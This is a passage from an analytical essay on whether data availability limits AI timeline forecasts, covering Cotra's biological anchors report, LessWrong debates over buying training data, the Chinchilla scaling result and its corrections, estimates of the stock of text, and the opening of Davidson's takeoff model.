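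Jennifer Lin, another critic they cite, thought the simulation could account for a significant fraction of the total cost. Given the state of virtual reality, she did not expect the technology itself to hold up progress. None of this changes the overall forecast much, because the anchor has only 10% of the weight and involves amounts of computation that would not be affordable until late in the century. It matters more to people who use the anchor as an upper bound because they think repeating evolution would surely be enough.

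### What the 10% outside the anchors covers

Cotra also reserved 10% for the possibility that all six anchors are too low. She defined this as the probability that training would take more computation than the evolution anchor predicts, "even given access to the requisite data and environments", so it does not cover a lack of data or environments. For example, if 1e38 FLOP would be enough to train a long-horizon model but nobody could build the year-long tasks it needs, that failure would not count toward the 10%.

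The other 90% is the probability, under the same condition, that the evolution anchor or something requiring less compute would work. Cotra then divided this 90% among the six anchors, so every weight in the forecast is conditional on the data being available.

Her reasons for choosing 10% also concern computation. Machines had learned to recognise objects and control movement with vastly less computation than evolution used, and AlphaStar's entire training run used less than evolution did in a second. Natural selection was also wasteful, with populations larger than the search required and a noisy signal of which animals were fitter. She thought 25% would be defensible and could not see how anyone would defend 50% or more. Someone could accept all of these reasons and still expect data to cause a long delay.

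She came closer to discussing data availability when she explained why the long-horizon estimate might be too low. One possible reason was that training would require orders of magnitude more experience than ten data points per parameter. This uncertainty about the data requirement affects the forecast through the FLOP total, but it doesn't cover whether developers could obtain the experience.

In the timeline calculation, Cotra assumed that transformative AI will not arrive this century if the requirement exceeds the evolution anchor. The 10% probability of that case therefore limits the forecast to 90% in any year up to 2100, and the forecast for 2100 is roughly 78%. Allowing for missing data would lower it further. If there were an 80% chance of having suitable data by 2100, independent of whether enough computation was available, the 78% would fall to about 62%.

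Cotra conceded elsewhere in the report that the probability should be lowered to account for the chance that datasets and environments will not be ready when the computation is. She did not include this reduction when she built the distribution in Part 3. There, she cut the probability of amounts of computation that companies could already afford, set aside the 10%, and weighted the anchors. In her interview with Filan, she said that her own distribution was somewhat wider than the model's output because the model might be wrong. This widening does not replace the reduction, because it moves probability earlier as well as later.

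### Karnofsky's summaries

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, gave the limitation more prominence than Cotra did. In an earlier summary, he had called her forecast the one he found most informative, but warned that it required many assumptions and uncertain estimates. In a second article, *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, he wrote that the method "acts as if" the availability of computation were the only major obstacle to transformative AI, and that it probably isn't. He again warned of a long delay, this time because training data and environments for some crucial tasks might be extremely hard to get.

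He contrasted Cotra's method with climate models, which, as he understood them, combine estimates of every major influence on temperature into a best guess. Her method leaves out factors that are "almost certain to be significant", so he did not treat its median as the most likely date. He used the method to set limits on reasonable opinion, and thought Cotra mostly agreed.

Karnofsky also doubted that developers would train a transformative model in one enormous run on long tasks. He expected narrow AI systems to spread through the economy first. Developers could then more easily collect data on how people interact with these systems, and would use it to train broader ones. Much of the missing data would therefore come from earlier AI products. This is a better reason to expect the data to be available than a large budget alone, although it works best for tasks that people already do with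 software. It also makes T(data) depend on how quickly businesses adopt AI, which is not an input to Cotra's model.

His own probabilities were 50% by 2060, two in three by 2100 and at least 10% by 2036. He had lowered the 2060 figure from the 60% to 65% that his degree of surprise would normally imply, citing the burden of proof on such a large claim. For the later dates, he argued that if data became the main obstacle once computation was plentiful, developers would have strong incentives to overcome it and several decades to do so. This argument about effort supports some optimism about 2060 or 2100, but it doesn't show that every crucial task can be turned into training data.

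Between them, Cotra and Karnofsky made most of the assumption about data explicit. They said that the forecast assumes enough data will be available, that this might be wrong, and that the forecast would then be too early. Cotra also explained why she left out the cost of running environments. Neither estimated how likely the data was to be late, how long the delay would be, or how much it would cost to collect the data and build the environments.

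These omissions matter most for the early years of the forecast. Cotra told Filan that the biggest question for Open Philanthropy's decisions was whether transformative AI was reasonably likely within 10 to 20 years, and that the organisation had suspected a probability of at least 10% by 2036. Developers would also have the least time to prepare data in that period. Karnofsky wrote that 15 years might not be long enough to assemble the right training data and environments, even with plenty of computation, which was one of his reasons for rejecting a probability above 50% by 2036. Cotra's distribution reaches 10% in 2031. If developers had an even chance of having the data ready by then, the probability of transformative AI by 2031 would be 5%.

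## The dispute over whether money can buy the missing data

Cotra and Karnofsky had both granted that data might arrive late. At the end of 2021, LessWrong readers argued over how much this should change the forecast, in the comments on a post by Karnofsky defending the report against Eliezer Yudkowsky. Yudkowsky, an AI theorist, had dismissed estimates based on brains and evolution as uninformative about when AI would arrive. Karnofsky answered that Cotra's estimate works as a "soft upper bound". He reasoned that if brute-force training of an enormous model would succeed, somebody should build transformative AI by the time that training is affordable, and perhaps earlier by a cheaper method.

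Missing data is a more serious problem for this defence than a more efficient method would be. A more efficient method would be consistent with the bound, because it would bring transformative AI sooner. But if nobody has the data that brute-force training requires, transformative AI could easily arrive after the bound. Karnofsky had partly allowed for this, because his version of the bound combined the computation with decades in which people could produce new ideas and environments.

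### Why text was a lucky case

In *All of greghb's Comments + Replies*, the commenter greghb, who had worked on tests for language models, thought the weakest part of Cotra's report was its short concession that the probability should be lowered in case datasets and environments are not ready. He thought developers of language models had been lucky, because people had already written a vast amount of text that could be used to train models to predict the next word. Developers therefore always had an obvious use for more computation. If text turned out to carry too weak a signal, they would be stuck. A forecaster would then have to estimate what data could train a general intelligence, and the only upper bound greghb could offer was the complete history of life on Earth.

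He admitted that he had skimmed the report. Cotra did say more about data than the sentence he quoted, but did not say when the data would be ready, which was his question.

Part of his worry was about measurement. To train a model on a skill, a developer needs a way to score it, and greghb thought researchers had no good score for general command of language, only many narrow tests that a model could pass for the wrong reasons. Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, asked what was wrong with perplexity, the standard measure of how badly a model predicts text, and cited an essay arguing that models with lower perplexity also do better on other measures of language ability. The reply was that the essay relied on two very small experiments, with 8 and 24 data points, and on human judgements of whether a model sounded human, which are easy to game. Nobody knew how much text a model would need before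 good prediction amounted to general ability.

His example was physics textbooks with the answers printed at the back. A model would have to work out the exercises to predict those answers, so training on text puts some pressure on it to learn physics. He could not say whether that pressure was enough, and he doubted that GPT-3 was learning any physics. Later language models do solve such exercises, so his doubt now looks less justified. But their developers also trained them on problems written for that purpose, so their success does not show that ordinary text would have been enough.

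### What a billion dollars would buy

Kokotajlo thought that developers could usually get more data by "throwing money at" the problem. He imagined a technology company that spends $10 billion on computation for one training run. It could spend another 10% of that sum to pay 2,000 professionals $100,000 a year for five years to build environments and to collect and select data. The company would probably already have a large workforce and products that gather data, and it could use the results in more than one run.

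The cost is clearly affordable. Even if the billion dollars came out of the computing budget, Cotra's trends would make up the loss in about six weeks.

Whether the labour would be enough depends on what the professionals make. Over five years they would work about 20 million hours. If they spent that time writing 1,000 words an hour, they would produce 20 billion words, less than a tenth of the text that GPT-3 trained on.

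To supply all the data for Cotra's brain-sized model, each hour of work would have to yield about 33 million data points. The professionals would therefore have to build things that produce data in bulk, such as simulators, automatic tests and models that imitate human raters. Kokotajlo did mention environments, so this arithmetic doesn't refute his argument, but the argument then depends on whether people know how to build the right environments. His argument is much stronger if the genome anchor gives the right number of long tasks, because a model would then need about 20 billion of them and each hour of work would have to yield only a thousand.

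greghb agreed that money can buy some kinds of data, such as translated texts or videos with written descriptions. But he thought these familiar cases gave a misleading impression. Researchers had worked on them because the data was easy to get, so they reveal little about tasks that would transform the economy. He didn't claim that research could never produce the harder data, only that a forecaster cannot settle the matter in a footnote by assuming that enough resources will solve it.

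A similar exchange followed *Environments as a bottleneck in AGI development*, a post about whether a lack of suitable environments would hold back artificial general intelligence. One commenter noted that the lack of a good simulator had not stopped anyone from mastering Go, and that OpenAI had trained GPT-3 without going through all of its text even once. The post's author replied that progress within existing environments is not very useful evidence, because the question is whether better environments would bring researchers closer to general intelligence. The author also conceded that the case for a bottleneck was much weaker for the present than for the coming decades.

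The warning about easy cases is sound, but it doesn't show that the remaining cases are beyond reach. Kokotajlo made this point, replying that the harder data had proved too hard only for the effort people had put in so far. He also asked whether ten years of little progress on data meant that the next ten would bring little too, and whether greghb therefore expected transformative AI to take something like 50 years. greghb answered that he hadn't worked out how to turn the problem into a date, and that his estimate might end up even later. Neither of them had a trend in data to extrapolate, whereas Cotra had one for computation, which helps to explain why her model projects computation but not data.

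Kokotajlo's other reason for ranking computation first was the "bitter lesson", the observation that general methods with more computation tend to beat methods that rely on human expertise. He also said that most of the people he trusted on the subject saw computation as the main bottleneck. greghb had the opposite impression of language researchers, many of whom thought their tests were poor and their field had lost direction. These are reports about two groups of acquaintances, and he acknowledged that his was not a survey. The bitter lesson doesn't settle the question either, because it is about how to use computation, and most of its successes came on problems that already had plenty of examples or a simulator.

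### Whether one learnable task is enough

A data shortage would delay transformative AI only if it affected every task that could bring such AI about. Kokotajlo argued that being able to buy the data for just one transformative or dangerous task would be enough, even if many other tasks remained infeasible.

greghb doubted that the tasks were separate. In complexity theory, which studies how hard problems are for computers, some problems are related so closely that an efficient method for any one of them would yield an efficient method for all. He suggested that most transformative tasks might be related in the same way. Answering questions sounds like a different task from translation, for example, but anyone can ask how to say a passage in French. A long list of tasks might then be one very hard task under many names.

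The difference greatly affects the odds. Suppose ten candidate tasks each have a 10% chance of having suitable data by some year. If the chances are independent, there is a 65% chance that at least one task has its data by then. If all ten are really the same task, the chance is still 10%.

But the comparison with complexity theory also supports Kokotajlo's position. If the tasks are equivalent, a developer can pick the one with the cheapest data, and a system that masters it can do the rest. This argument depends on whether data carries over between tasks as well as ability does. A system that could answer any question could also translate, but training a system on a million history questions would not teach it French. greghb called his own argument speculative, and at most it makes a long list of tasks less reassuring.

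Karnofsky found some merit in the "only one" argument, since AI need not replicate everything that people can do. He objected that if automating any of five or more independent tasks would transform the world, such transformations should have been more common in the past. Their rarity is weak evidence, because earlier machines could automate very little thinking of any kind, and that one limitation could have blocked all the tasks. But a shared obstacle like this would also mean that AI could now automate either all of the tasks or none of them.

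Adding dangerous tasks to the list introduces a different question from Cotra's, because an AI system could be dangerous without speeding up economic growth tenfold. Data for a dangerous task might bring forward the date at which people should worry without changing Cotra's date.

### What people show about the need for data

People become generally intelligent with ordinary life experience, some books and a lot of conversation. Kokotajlo took this as proof that a system can manage without much data, or at least without data that is hard to get. greghb replied that evolution has already shaped a child's brain over a very long time. Cotra's estimates assume something like a transformer, the network design behind GPT-3, which would learn far less from a childhood's experience than an infant does. Kokotajlo answered that researchers might copy what evolution had produced, or find that most of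 the brain's complexity is unnecessary. He may be right, but his answer relies on better algorithms, and greghb pointed out that this meant giving up the idea that developers lack only computation.

Karnofsky agreed with greghb here. He guessed that a network starting from random settings would need extensive training before it could learn as efficiently as a person, but he said this was far from obvious and that some AI scientists disagreed.

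By Cotra's formula, a brain-sized model would need 650,000 times as much experience as a person has by the age of 32, even if each data point lasts only one second. A model that learned as a person does would need neither that data nor most of the computation. The human example therefore supports her lifetime anchor, to which she gave a weight of 5%, but it doesn't show that the data for the other anchors will exist.

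More efficient learning could still solve a data shortage, but the date would depend on when researchers find the method, which trends in the price of computation cannot predict. Another commenter, jacob_cannell, proposed tracking how quickly data efficiency improves and estimating when it will match the brain's. This would give the argument a date if people could agree on how to measure efficiency across such different learners.

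Another suggestion in the thread was to list the tasks an ordinary person can do and work out which experiences a person needs to learn each one. Researchers could then check which of those experiences were missing from AI systems' training. This is the most practical reply greghb received, since it addresses his complaint that nobody knew what the right datasets look like. The list would probably be too short, though, because the experiences that are enough for a child may not be enough for a network that starts from random settings.

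### Whether the forecast already allows for a data bottleneck

Kokotajlo also argued that the forecast already accounted for the objection, in the 10% probability that Cotra had reserved outside her anchors. He could think of two reasons why even repeating evolution a billion times might fail. Evolutionary search might be unable to find some crucial design, or data and environments might be an extremely strong bottleneck. He therefore interpreted her as giving about 5% to a data bottleneck, and invited anyone who thought this too low to enter 25% or another figure in her spreadsheet.

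Cotra's wording rules this reading out. She defined the 10% on the condition that the necessary data and environments are available, so none of it accounts for a data bottleneck.

Changing the number in the spreadsheet would not fix the forecast either, because it would cut the probability by the same fraction in every year. If the reserve rises to 25% and the other weights shrink in proportion, the probability falls by a sixth, from 10% to about 8% in 2031 and from 78% to 65% in 2100. A data shortage should matter most in the early years, as Cotra expected. She wrote that her model probably overestimates the chance of transformative AI for a year like 2025, when datasets, testing or regulation could hold developers up, and probably underestimates it for a year like 2075, because somebody might have found an entirely different path by then.

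greghb wanted an analysis of what it would take to make the right datasets and environments, done as carefully as Cotra's analysis of computation, rather than a larger number. Kokotajlo agreed that the model should include data requirements explicitly and put this fairly high on his list of improvements, but he still did not think the problem was especially hard.

A reader of Karnofsky's lay summary objected to its claim that paying for the computation "would be enough to develop transformative AI". The reader said that Cotra assumes computation is the bottleneck, not that it is all anyone needs. On her projections, companies would be willing to spend a billion dollars or more on a single training run by about 2025, and it was quite plausible that they could then also afford the researchers and the data for some transformative task. The reader also imagined chatbots that learn inefficiently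 but make up for it by learning from conversations with millions of people every day. Karnofsky changed the sentence on his blog, Cold Takes, so that transformative AI "would (likely) follow".

The new wording describes Cotra's position better, but the position still depends on the assumption that there will be enough data. A company's ability to pay supports that assumption only where somebody knows what to buy.

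### Why Karnofsky kept the estimates

Karnofsky replied in the thread and agreed with greghb on most of his disagreements with Kokotajlo. He called the objection one of the most compelling to the report, and stronger than the points Yudkowsky had focused on. He found it plausible that datasets and environments would be a major obstacle, and thought the report would be much better if it discussed them more. He had already believed all this while Cotra was drafting the report, and he remained sympathetic to her final numbers.

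His main reason was that developers would concentrate their efforts on data if it became the scarce input. He guessed that they would then find a way to get it in time, unless every way was prohibitively difficult. The same argument supported his own probabilities for 2060 and 2100.

This is a good reason to doubt that a shortage would be permanent, but it also suggests a delay. If developers start working on data only after computation becomes plentiful, they start around the forecast date, and transformative AI arrives later by however long that work takes. They could avoid the delay by starting early, and a company that foresaw the shortage would have reason to do so.

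Karnofsky also named some likely sources of data. The internet already contains an enormous amount of information about human life, and AI systems could help find and clean more of it. Developers could record researchers, contractors and volunteers at work, or design products such as Siri with data collection in mind. He thought these sources suited science and engineering especially well, and that automating those fields might be enough. This argument is better than the "only one" argument because it names the task. Its weakness is that papers and finished code mostly preserve what worked. A model learning to run a research project would also need data on failed attempts and the decisions made along the way, which somebody would have to start recording years in advance.

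Like Cotra, he thought that competition among AI systems might replace human records, and he doubted that developers would need to copy details such as how our ancestors found food. He expected such competition to take a lot of computation, so the idea offers little support for the lower anchors, whose totals are too small to include it.

### What developers now buy

Developers have since adopted much of Kokotajlo's plan. They commission data from experts, and specialist companies build training environments for them one at a time. In *A Stargate for Data*, the blogger willdepue credits teams dedicated to collecting such material with much of the past year's visible progress. willdepue argues that the leading models used to feel alike because they had trained on largely the same internet text, and that they began to diverge once laboratories collected their own data, with OpenAI pulling ahead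 in mathematics and Anthropic in cybersecurity. If this is right, money can buy data that makes a large difference, and two companies with similar computation can get different results because of their data. The second point would support greghb's view that data deserves its own analysis.

It does not show that money can buy data for every important task. A computer can check a proof or detect a successful break-in, so work in mathematics and cybersecurity is again comparatively easy to score. A rival explanation is that environments have improved mainly because better AI systems help to build them, and that models transfer skills to fields for which nobody bought expert labels. If so, what developers pay experts is a poor guide to how much useful data they can obtain.

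Experts also cannot demonstrate work that is better than their own. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* argues that AI systems beyond human level would have to produce their own training data, through scored practice or by thinking for longer. It predicts that this would slow progress but not stop it, with each step perhaps taking 50% longer.

For Cotra's medium and long horizons, human speed becomes a limit well before that point. In five years, Kokotajlo's 2,000 professionals could complete 10,000 year-long projects. Even the genome anchor would need 20 billion long tasks, two million times as many.

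## How the 2022 Chinchilla result changed the data requirement

*Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud et al., 2022), a DeepMind paper, raised the estimate of how much data a model of a given size needs. It concluded that, to make the best use of a fixed amount of training compute, developers should scale parameters and training tokens in equal proportion, at about 20 tokens per parameter. GPT-3 and the other large language models of the time had trained on fewer than two tokens per parameter.

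### What DeepMind measured

Developers had been following an earlier result by Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI, who recommended making the model 5.5 times larger and the training text only 1.8 times longer for each tenfold increase in the compute budget. Under that rule, text grows roughly as the 0.37 power of the parameter count. Cotra had drawn on the same work for her formula, but her exponent of 0.8 was already closer to 1, at which text and parameters grow in equal proportion.

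DeepMind trained more than 400 models, with 70 million to 16 billion parameters, on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens. It compared them by their loss, which measures how badly a model predicts the next token, and estimated the best division of compute between model size and training data in three ways. In one, it trained models of fixed sizes for different lengths of time and recorded which size had the lowest loss at each level of compute. In another, it fixed nine compute budgets and varied the model size within each. As size increases, the loss falls because the model has more capacity, then rises because the model uses up the budget before it has seen enough text. The researchers fitted a parabola to each curve to find its lowest point.

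The last method fitted a single formula to all the runs, where P is the number of parameters and D the number of tokens:

loss = E + A / P^a + B / D^b

E is the loss that would remain with a model of unlimited size and unlimited text. The second term is the loss added by the model's limited size, and the third is the loss added by limited text. All three methods implied that parameters and tokens should each grow roughly as the square root of compute.

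DeepMind traced part of the disagreement with Kaplan to the learning rate, which sets how far each training step shifts the parameters. Developers lower it gradually, so a run ends with fine adjustments. Kaplan and colleagues used the same schedule for every run and took some measurements partway through, before the fine adjustments. Those measurements understated how well models perform when trained on less text.

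To test the result, DeepMind trained a model called Chinchilla with the same amount of compute as its earlier model Gopher. Gopher had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens. Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, more than four times as much text. On MMLU, a set of exam-style questions in 57 subjects, Chinchilla averaged 67.6% and Gopher 60.0%. Chinchilla did better in 51 subjects and worse in four. The researchers warned that a model trained on more text may also have seen more of the test material, so they put less weight on tests of text prediction, where they thought this was most likely.

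"Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models" provides good evidence for its scaling rule at the sizes it tested, but Chinchilla and Gopher were its only two comparable runs at large scale. The paper also reports signs that the best models at high compute might be even smaller than the rule suggested.

### What later researchers corrected

Later researchers found errors in DeepMind's analysis, but the ratio of about 20 tokens per parameter held up. *Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) reconstructed 240 data points from a published figure and refitted the loss formula. DeepMind's constants imply about 70 tokens per parameter, which contradicts its other two methods and the ratio it used to train Chinchilla. Its fitting program had averaged the errors over the runs instead of adding them, so it stopped before finding the best constants. The corrected constants give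 a ratio of about 20. DeepMind's error margins were also far too narrow, since margins that tight would have required about 600,000 training runs.

In *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025) found that DeepMind's parameter counts differed by up to 15.2% from the counts implied by the model designs it listed. They repeated the fit with three versions of the counts and got about 20 training tokens per parameter each time.

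*Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* (Xu, Elmatad and colleagues, 2026) showed that the parabolas can put the lowest point in the wrong place, because a parabola is symmetric and the real curve often isn't. The error grows when a developer extrapolates to larger runs. On data from Meta's Llama 3, the method recommends about 60% too many tokens for a run of 3.8e25 FLOP, which wastes 6.5% of the compute. Fitting the loss formula directly, as Besiroglu and colleagues did to get their ratio of 20, largely avoids this bias. But the Llama example also suggests that a developer can depart a long way from the ideal ratio without wasting much compute, so the ratio doesn't set a precise data requirement.

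The best ratio also depends on the quality of the text and on the developer's goal. Besiroglu and colleagues cite work by the Chinese company DeepSeek, which found that the best ratio is lower when the text is of higher quality. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) stresses that 20 tokens per parameter is best only for minimising loss at a fixed training budget. Developers now deliberately train small models at far higher ratios, because a small model is cheaper to run once trained.

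### The effect on Cotra's formula

In Cotra's formula, the Chinchilla result raises the exponent on parameters from 0.8 to 1. The constant K must also change, because keeping it at 1,700 would require 1,700 data points per parameter. At three tokens per subjective second, Chinchilla's 20 tokens per parameter equal about seven subjective seconds, so the new rule for text is about seven one-second data points per parameter.

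For Cotra's brain-sized model with 3e14 parameters, the Chinchilla rule gives 6e15 tokens. Her original constants give about 2e15 at a one-second horizon, so the data requirement triples. If the compute requirement also triples, the forecast date moves a little over a year later under her trends.

The new rule also explains the mismatch between Cotra's constants and GPT-3's training. It gives 3.5 trillion tokens for a model of GPT-3's size, within a factor of about two of the figure from her formula, so by DeepMind's standard OpenAI had used too little text.

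A commenter on LessWrong estimated a larger effect. If transformative models are 100,000 times larger than current ones, changing the exponent from 0.8 to 1 multiplies the data and the compute by ten, which the commenter thought would delay the forecast by a few years. This assumes that the old and new rules agree at the size of current models. Cotra's central model is only about 1,700 times larger than GPT-3, and over that range the same reasoning gives a factor of 4.4. Her forecast also already included part of the change, because she used a broad range for the exponent.

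The rule also shows what 1e31 FLOP, Cotra's published median for short horizons, would mean as a training run for a language model. With 20 tokens per parameter, the usual approximation becomes:

training FLOP ≈ 6 × P × 20P = 120 × P²

Setting this equal to 1e31 gives about 2.9e14 parameters and 5.8e15 tokens. The parameter count is almost exactly Cotra's central value, although she based hers on the brain and this calculation doesn't. The close match is partly luck, given how wide her ranges were.

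The calculated number of tokens is uncertain because the run would use about 17 million times as much compute as Chinchilla, and a small change in the fitted exponents greatly changes the result at that scale. The corrected constants from Besiroglu and colleagues give 3.7e14 parameters and 4.5e15 tokens, or 12 tokens per parameter. DeepMind's original constants give 8e13 parameters and 2e16 tokens.

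An exponent of 1 may not apply to other kinds of data either. DeepMind got similar results on a second collection of web text and on computer code, and expected a similar trade-off elsewhere. But Xu and colleagues used published fits for a model of speech and text and for one that handles several media, and in both, loss falls faster with added data than with added parameters. The fits imply that data should grow as about the 0.64 power of parameters for the first model and the 0.52 power for the second. Cotra applied one exponent to every kind of data, including year-long tasks for which nobody has measured it.

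### Why a cheaper method lengthened the forecast

DeepMind had found a way to get better models for the same compute, which should bring transformative AI closer. In Cotra's model, the same finding moves it further away, because training a given number of parameters well now takes more compute. Gopher illustrates both effects. On the corrected constants, a developer could match Gopher's loss with about half its compute by training a 47-billion-parameter model on about 900 billion tokens. But DeepMind estimated that optimally training a model of Gopher's full size would take 17 times the compute Gopher used.

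Cotra's forecast fixes the number of parameters because she derived the model's size from the brain. On LessWrong, nostalgebraist called this a weird feature of her method, since various efficiency improvements make its forecast date later. He thought the Chinchilla result ought to shorten actual timelines, except insofar as finding the data became a practical problem.

Under DeepMind's rule, a model can match Gopher with half the compute but needs three times as much text. For a given level of performance, the rule therefore makes T(compute) earlier and may make T(data) later.

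Readers argued about this again under Cotra's comments on the result. One objected that developers could still train models by the old rule, so discovering a better one could only shorten timelines. Another answered that the effect depends on what the forecaster holds fixed. In this reader's view, if the brain was trained roughly optimally, a brain-sized model needs more data than Cotra thought and the forecast date gets later, whereas aiming for a particular loss makes the date earlier. The first reader then asked why anyone would hold the size fixed, since new kinds of data and new designs were bound to change scaling.

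The objection is right that a new option can't make an old one worse, but that doesn't justify the original date. Cotra used scaling laws to predict how much data a brain-sized model needs before it can do transformative work, and these laws describe only how size and data affect the prediction of text. If they were a poor guide to that data requirement before 2022, they still are, even with a better exponent.

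Some readers thought a model much smaller than the brain might be enough. An animal can double its experience only by living twice as long or taking in information twice as fast, so evolution may have produced brains that are large for the amount of data they learn from. A developer who can supply more data could then use fewer parameters. Others replied that evolution itself acts as a long period of training, which would suggest the opposite, or that larger brains learn faster from the same experience and this speed makes people intelligent. The disagreement depends on what counts as the brain's training data, which nobody in the thread could settle. Even if the first group is right, a smaller model saves compute by using more data.

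### Cotra's 2022 update

Cotra (2022), in *Two year update on my personal AI timelines*, accepted that data should grow in proportion to parameters. In response to the argument that the same performance now took less compute, she explained that her forecast starts from a fixed model size, so for her the result meant that "we need more data than I might have thought". This implied later dates, but she judged her reasons for expecting earlier ones a lot stronger. Her probability of transformative AI by 2036 rose to 35%, and her median moved from about 2050 to 2040.

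The first of those reasons changed which data matters. In 2020 Cotra imagined a model that could do nearly everything a remote worker can do, especially in science. By 2022 she thought that automating most of machine learning research and engineering would be enough, because the resulting systems would speed up the rest. She expected that these models wouldn't have to learn new skills as efficiently as people do, so their training would need far fewer long tasks. She also gave explicit weight to a brain-sized language model trained at a horizon of about one subjective second, and expected that any further training by trial and error would need orders of magnitude less data.

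Cotra named several sources of data for programming: public code, companies' private code, recordings of engineers' keystrokes, and exercises written for the purpose, some by slightly smaller models. She also thought that code preserves most of the reasoning behind it, whereas a biology paper leaves out much of the thinking and experimentation. Focusing on programming addresses the problem of data availability better than anything in the 2020 report, because programming is a transformative task for which a lot of data already exists. It also makes the forecast depend less on long tasks and more on the total amount of text and code.

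A reader of the update asked whether language models would run out of data first. The reader compared 22 trillion data points, given as the report's median requirement, with nostalgebraist's estimate of 3.2 trillion publicly available tokens. Cotra's central values give a requirement of about 650 trillion data points, which makes the gap wider. Another reader expected data to stop being a prominent worry by 2025, because researchers had only just started to look for designs that need less of it.

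### The argument that data had become the constraint

The estimate of 3.2 trillion tokens comes from *chinchilla's wild implications*, a 2022 post by nostalgebraist. He argued that data, rather than model size, now limited the performance of language models. He wrote that developers would have to keep building enormous models only if something prevented them from using more data, and that they would then miss out on the large gains more data could have brought. He thought general text might be running out, but found the published descriptions of datasets too vague to tell. He considered the available data in specialised fields such as code tiny compared with the gains that more of it would bring. Like DeepMind, he assumed that a model never sees the same text twice.

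The loss formula supports his main point. With the corrected constants, Gopher's limited size adds about 0.05 to its loss, and its limited training text adds about 0.13. Making the model larger can reduce only the 0.05. If only 3.2 trillion tokens were available, developers couldn't optimally train even a model of GPT-3's size, which DeepMind projected would need 3.7 trillion.

However, according to Epoch AI's *Chinchilla Scaling*, nostalgebraist used faulty constants from DeepMind that exaggerate the problem. With DeepMind's published constants, no model of any size trained on 300 billion tokens could match Chinchilla. With the corrected constants, a model of about 2.2 trillion parameters could, using roughly seven times Chinchilla's compute. A large amount of extra compute can therefore replace some of the missing text.

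### How the requirement compares with the stock of text

Estimates of how much text exists have changed far more than the ratio of 20 tokens per parameter. In 2022, Epoch AI's *Will we run out of ML data?* projected that high-quality text would run out around 2024 and lower-quality text between 2032 and 2040. It assumed that trends in data use would continue without major gains in data efficiency, an assumption it called unrealistic. The later version, *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2024), estimated the stock of public human text at about 300 trillion tokens after adjusting for quality and repeated use, which is more than 90 times nostalgebraist's figure. It projected that language models would use all of this text between 2026 and 2032, or earlier if developers train models on much more text than the optimal ratio requires.

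| Training run | Tokens needed | Multiple of 300 trillion |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3e28 FLOP, DeepMind's projection for 10 trillion parameters | 2.2e14 | 0.7 |
| 1e31 FLOP, corrected constants | 4.5e15 | 15 |
| 1e31 FLOP, 20 tokens per parameter | 5.8e15 | 19 |
| 1e31 FLOP, DeepMind's original constants | 2e16 | 68 |

At 20 tokens per parameter, a run of 1e31 FLOP therefore needs about 19 times as much text as Villalobos and colleagues estimate is available. At that ratio, the available text is enough for runs of up to 2.7e28 FLOP, which a developer could afford in about 2032 on Cotra's trends for prices and spending. This limit is a little above the lifetime anchor's median of 1e28 FLOP, so there could be plenty of text if that anchor is right, but Cotra gave it a weight of only 5%.

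A developer with 1e31 FLOP could also train a larger model on the text that exists. With the corrected constants, using the full budget on 300 trillion tokens would give the same loss as a balanced run of about 1e30 FLOP. The data shortage would waste nine-tenths of the compute, equivalent to a delay of about two and a half years on Cotra's trends. Even a model with unlimited parameters, trained on 300 trillion tokens, would do no better than a balanced run of about 2e30 FLOP. These figures extrapolate from a formula fitted to models with at most 16 billion parameters, and the losses they compare differ by less than 0.01. Nobody knows how such a small difference would affect a model's abilities.

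Training on the same text several times would not close the gap, because the estimate of 300 trillion tokens already allows for repetition. The reader who raised the problem with Cotra mentioned other sources that don't count as public text, such as transcripts of audio and video, private conversations and email. Villalobos and colleagues also suggest that developers could use text generated by models, transfer learning from fields where data is plentiful, and methods that need less data. A combination of these could cover a 19-fold shortage, particularly since the requirement itself could be off by a factor of several. But the extra data would have to teach a model as much per token as human text does, and token counts can't show whether it would.

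The comparison covers only training runs on text. It leaves out the medium-horizon, long-horizon and genome anchors, which have 55% of the weight in Cotra's 2020 forecast. If the 20-to-1 ratio applied to year-long tasks, a brain-sized model would need 6e15 of them, nine times as many as her original formula gives. DeepMind's experiments provide no evidence that the ratio applies to such tasks, and more text would not supply them.

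## How the 2023 takeoff framework leaves data out of its equations

Davidson took Cotra's estimate of the training requirement and asked how quickly AI would improve on the way to it. His simulation, the Full Takeoff Model, tracks investment, research and automation, but not data, and calculates how growth in each of the three speeds up the other two.

### From effective compute to automated tasks

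At each step, the simulation calculates the effective compute in the largest training run. Davidson's summary for Open Philanthropy gives this as a product:

effective compute = software × FLOP per dollar × dollars spent on FLOP

Software here means the efficiency of training algorithms compared with those of 2020. If a developer can match a 2020 result with half the FLOP, software equals 2, so each FLOP counts as two.

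The simulation then converts effective compute into the share of cognitive tasks that AI can perform, from 20% at 1e32 FLOP to 100% at 1e36 in Davidson's central scenario. He called this 10,000-fold ratio the effective FLOP gap, and considered anything from about 10-fold to 100-million-fold plausible. He filled in the other percentages with an extrapolation he called "pretty hacky". To automate a task, companies also need enough computers to run AI in place of everyone who does it, but a shortage of computers rarely limited automation in his simulations.

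Human investment raises all three factors. Davidson assumed that once AI can automate about 6% of tasks, companies and governments "wake up" to its value and invest much faster. (Astral Codex Ten's *davidson on takeoff speeds* points out that investors had not yet woken up when he released the report in January 2023.) After this wake-up, spending on chips doubles about every three years, and the largest training run takes a growing share of the world's chips until it reaches a cap. Research improves the other two factors. FLOP per dollar doubles about five times each time cumulative research on chips doubles, and software doubles 1.25 times each time cumulative research on software doubles.

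### The feedback loops

AI then adds to the human effort. Davidson's *Takeoff speeds report* explains this with simplified equations. If AI performs a fraction f of the tasks in software research, the research input is:

software research = L^(1−f) × C^f

L is the number of human researchers, and C is the effective compute that runs AI researchers. As f goes from 0 to 1, research shifts from being done only by people to being done only by AI. Because C grows much faster than L, research accelerates as f rises.

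Chip research and the wider economy work in the same way, except that they also need physical capital, K, such as laboratories and machines:

chip research = K^0.3 × (L^(1−f) × C^f)^0.7

economic output = K^0.5 × (L^(1−f) × C^f)^0.5

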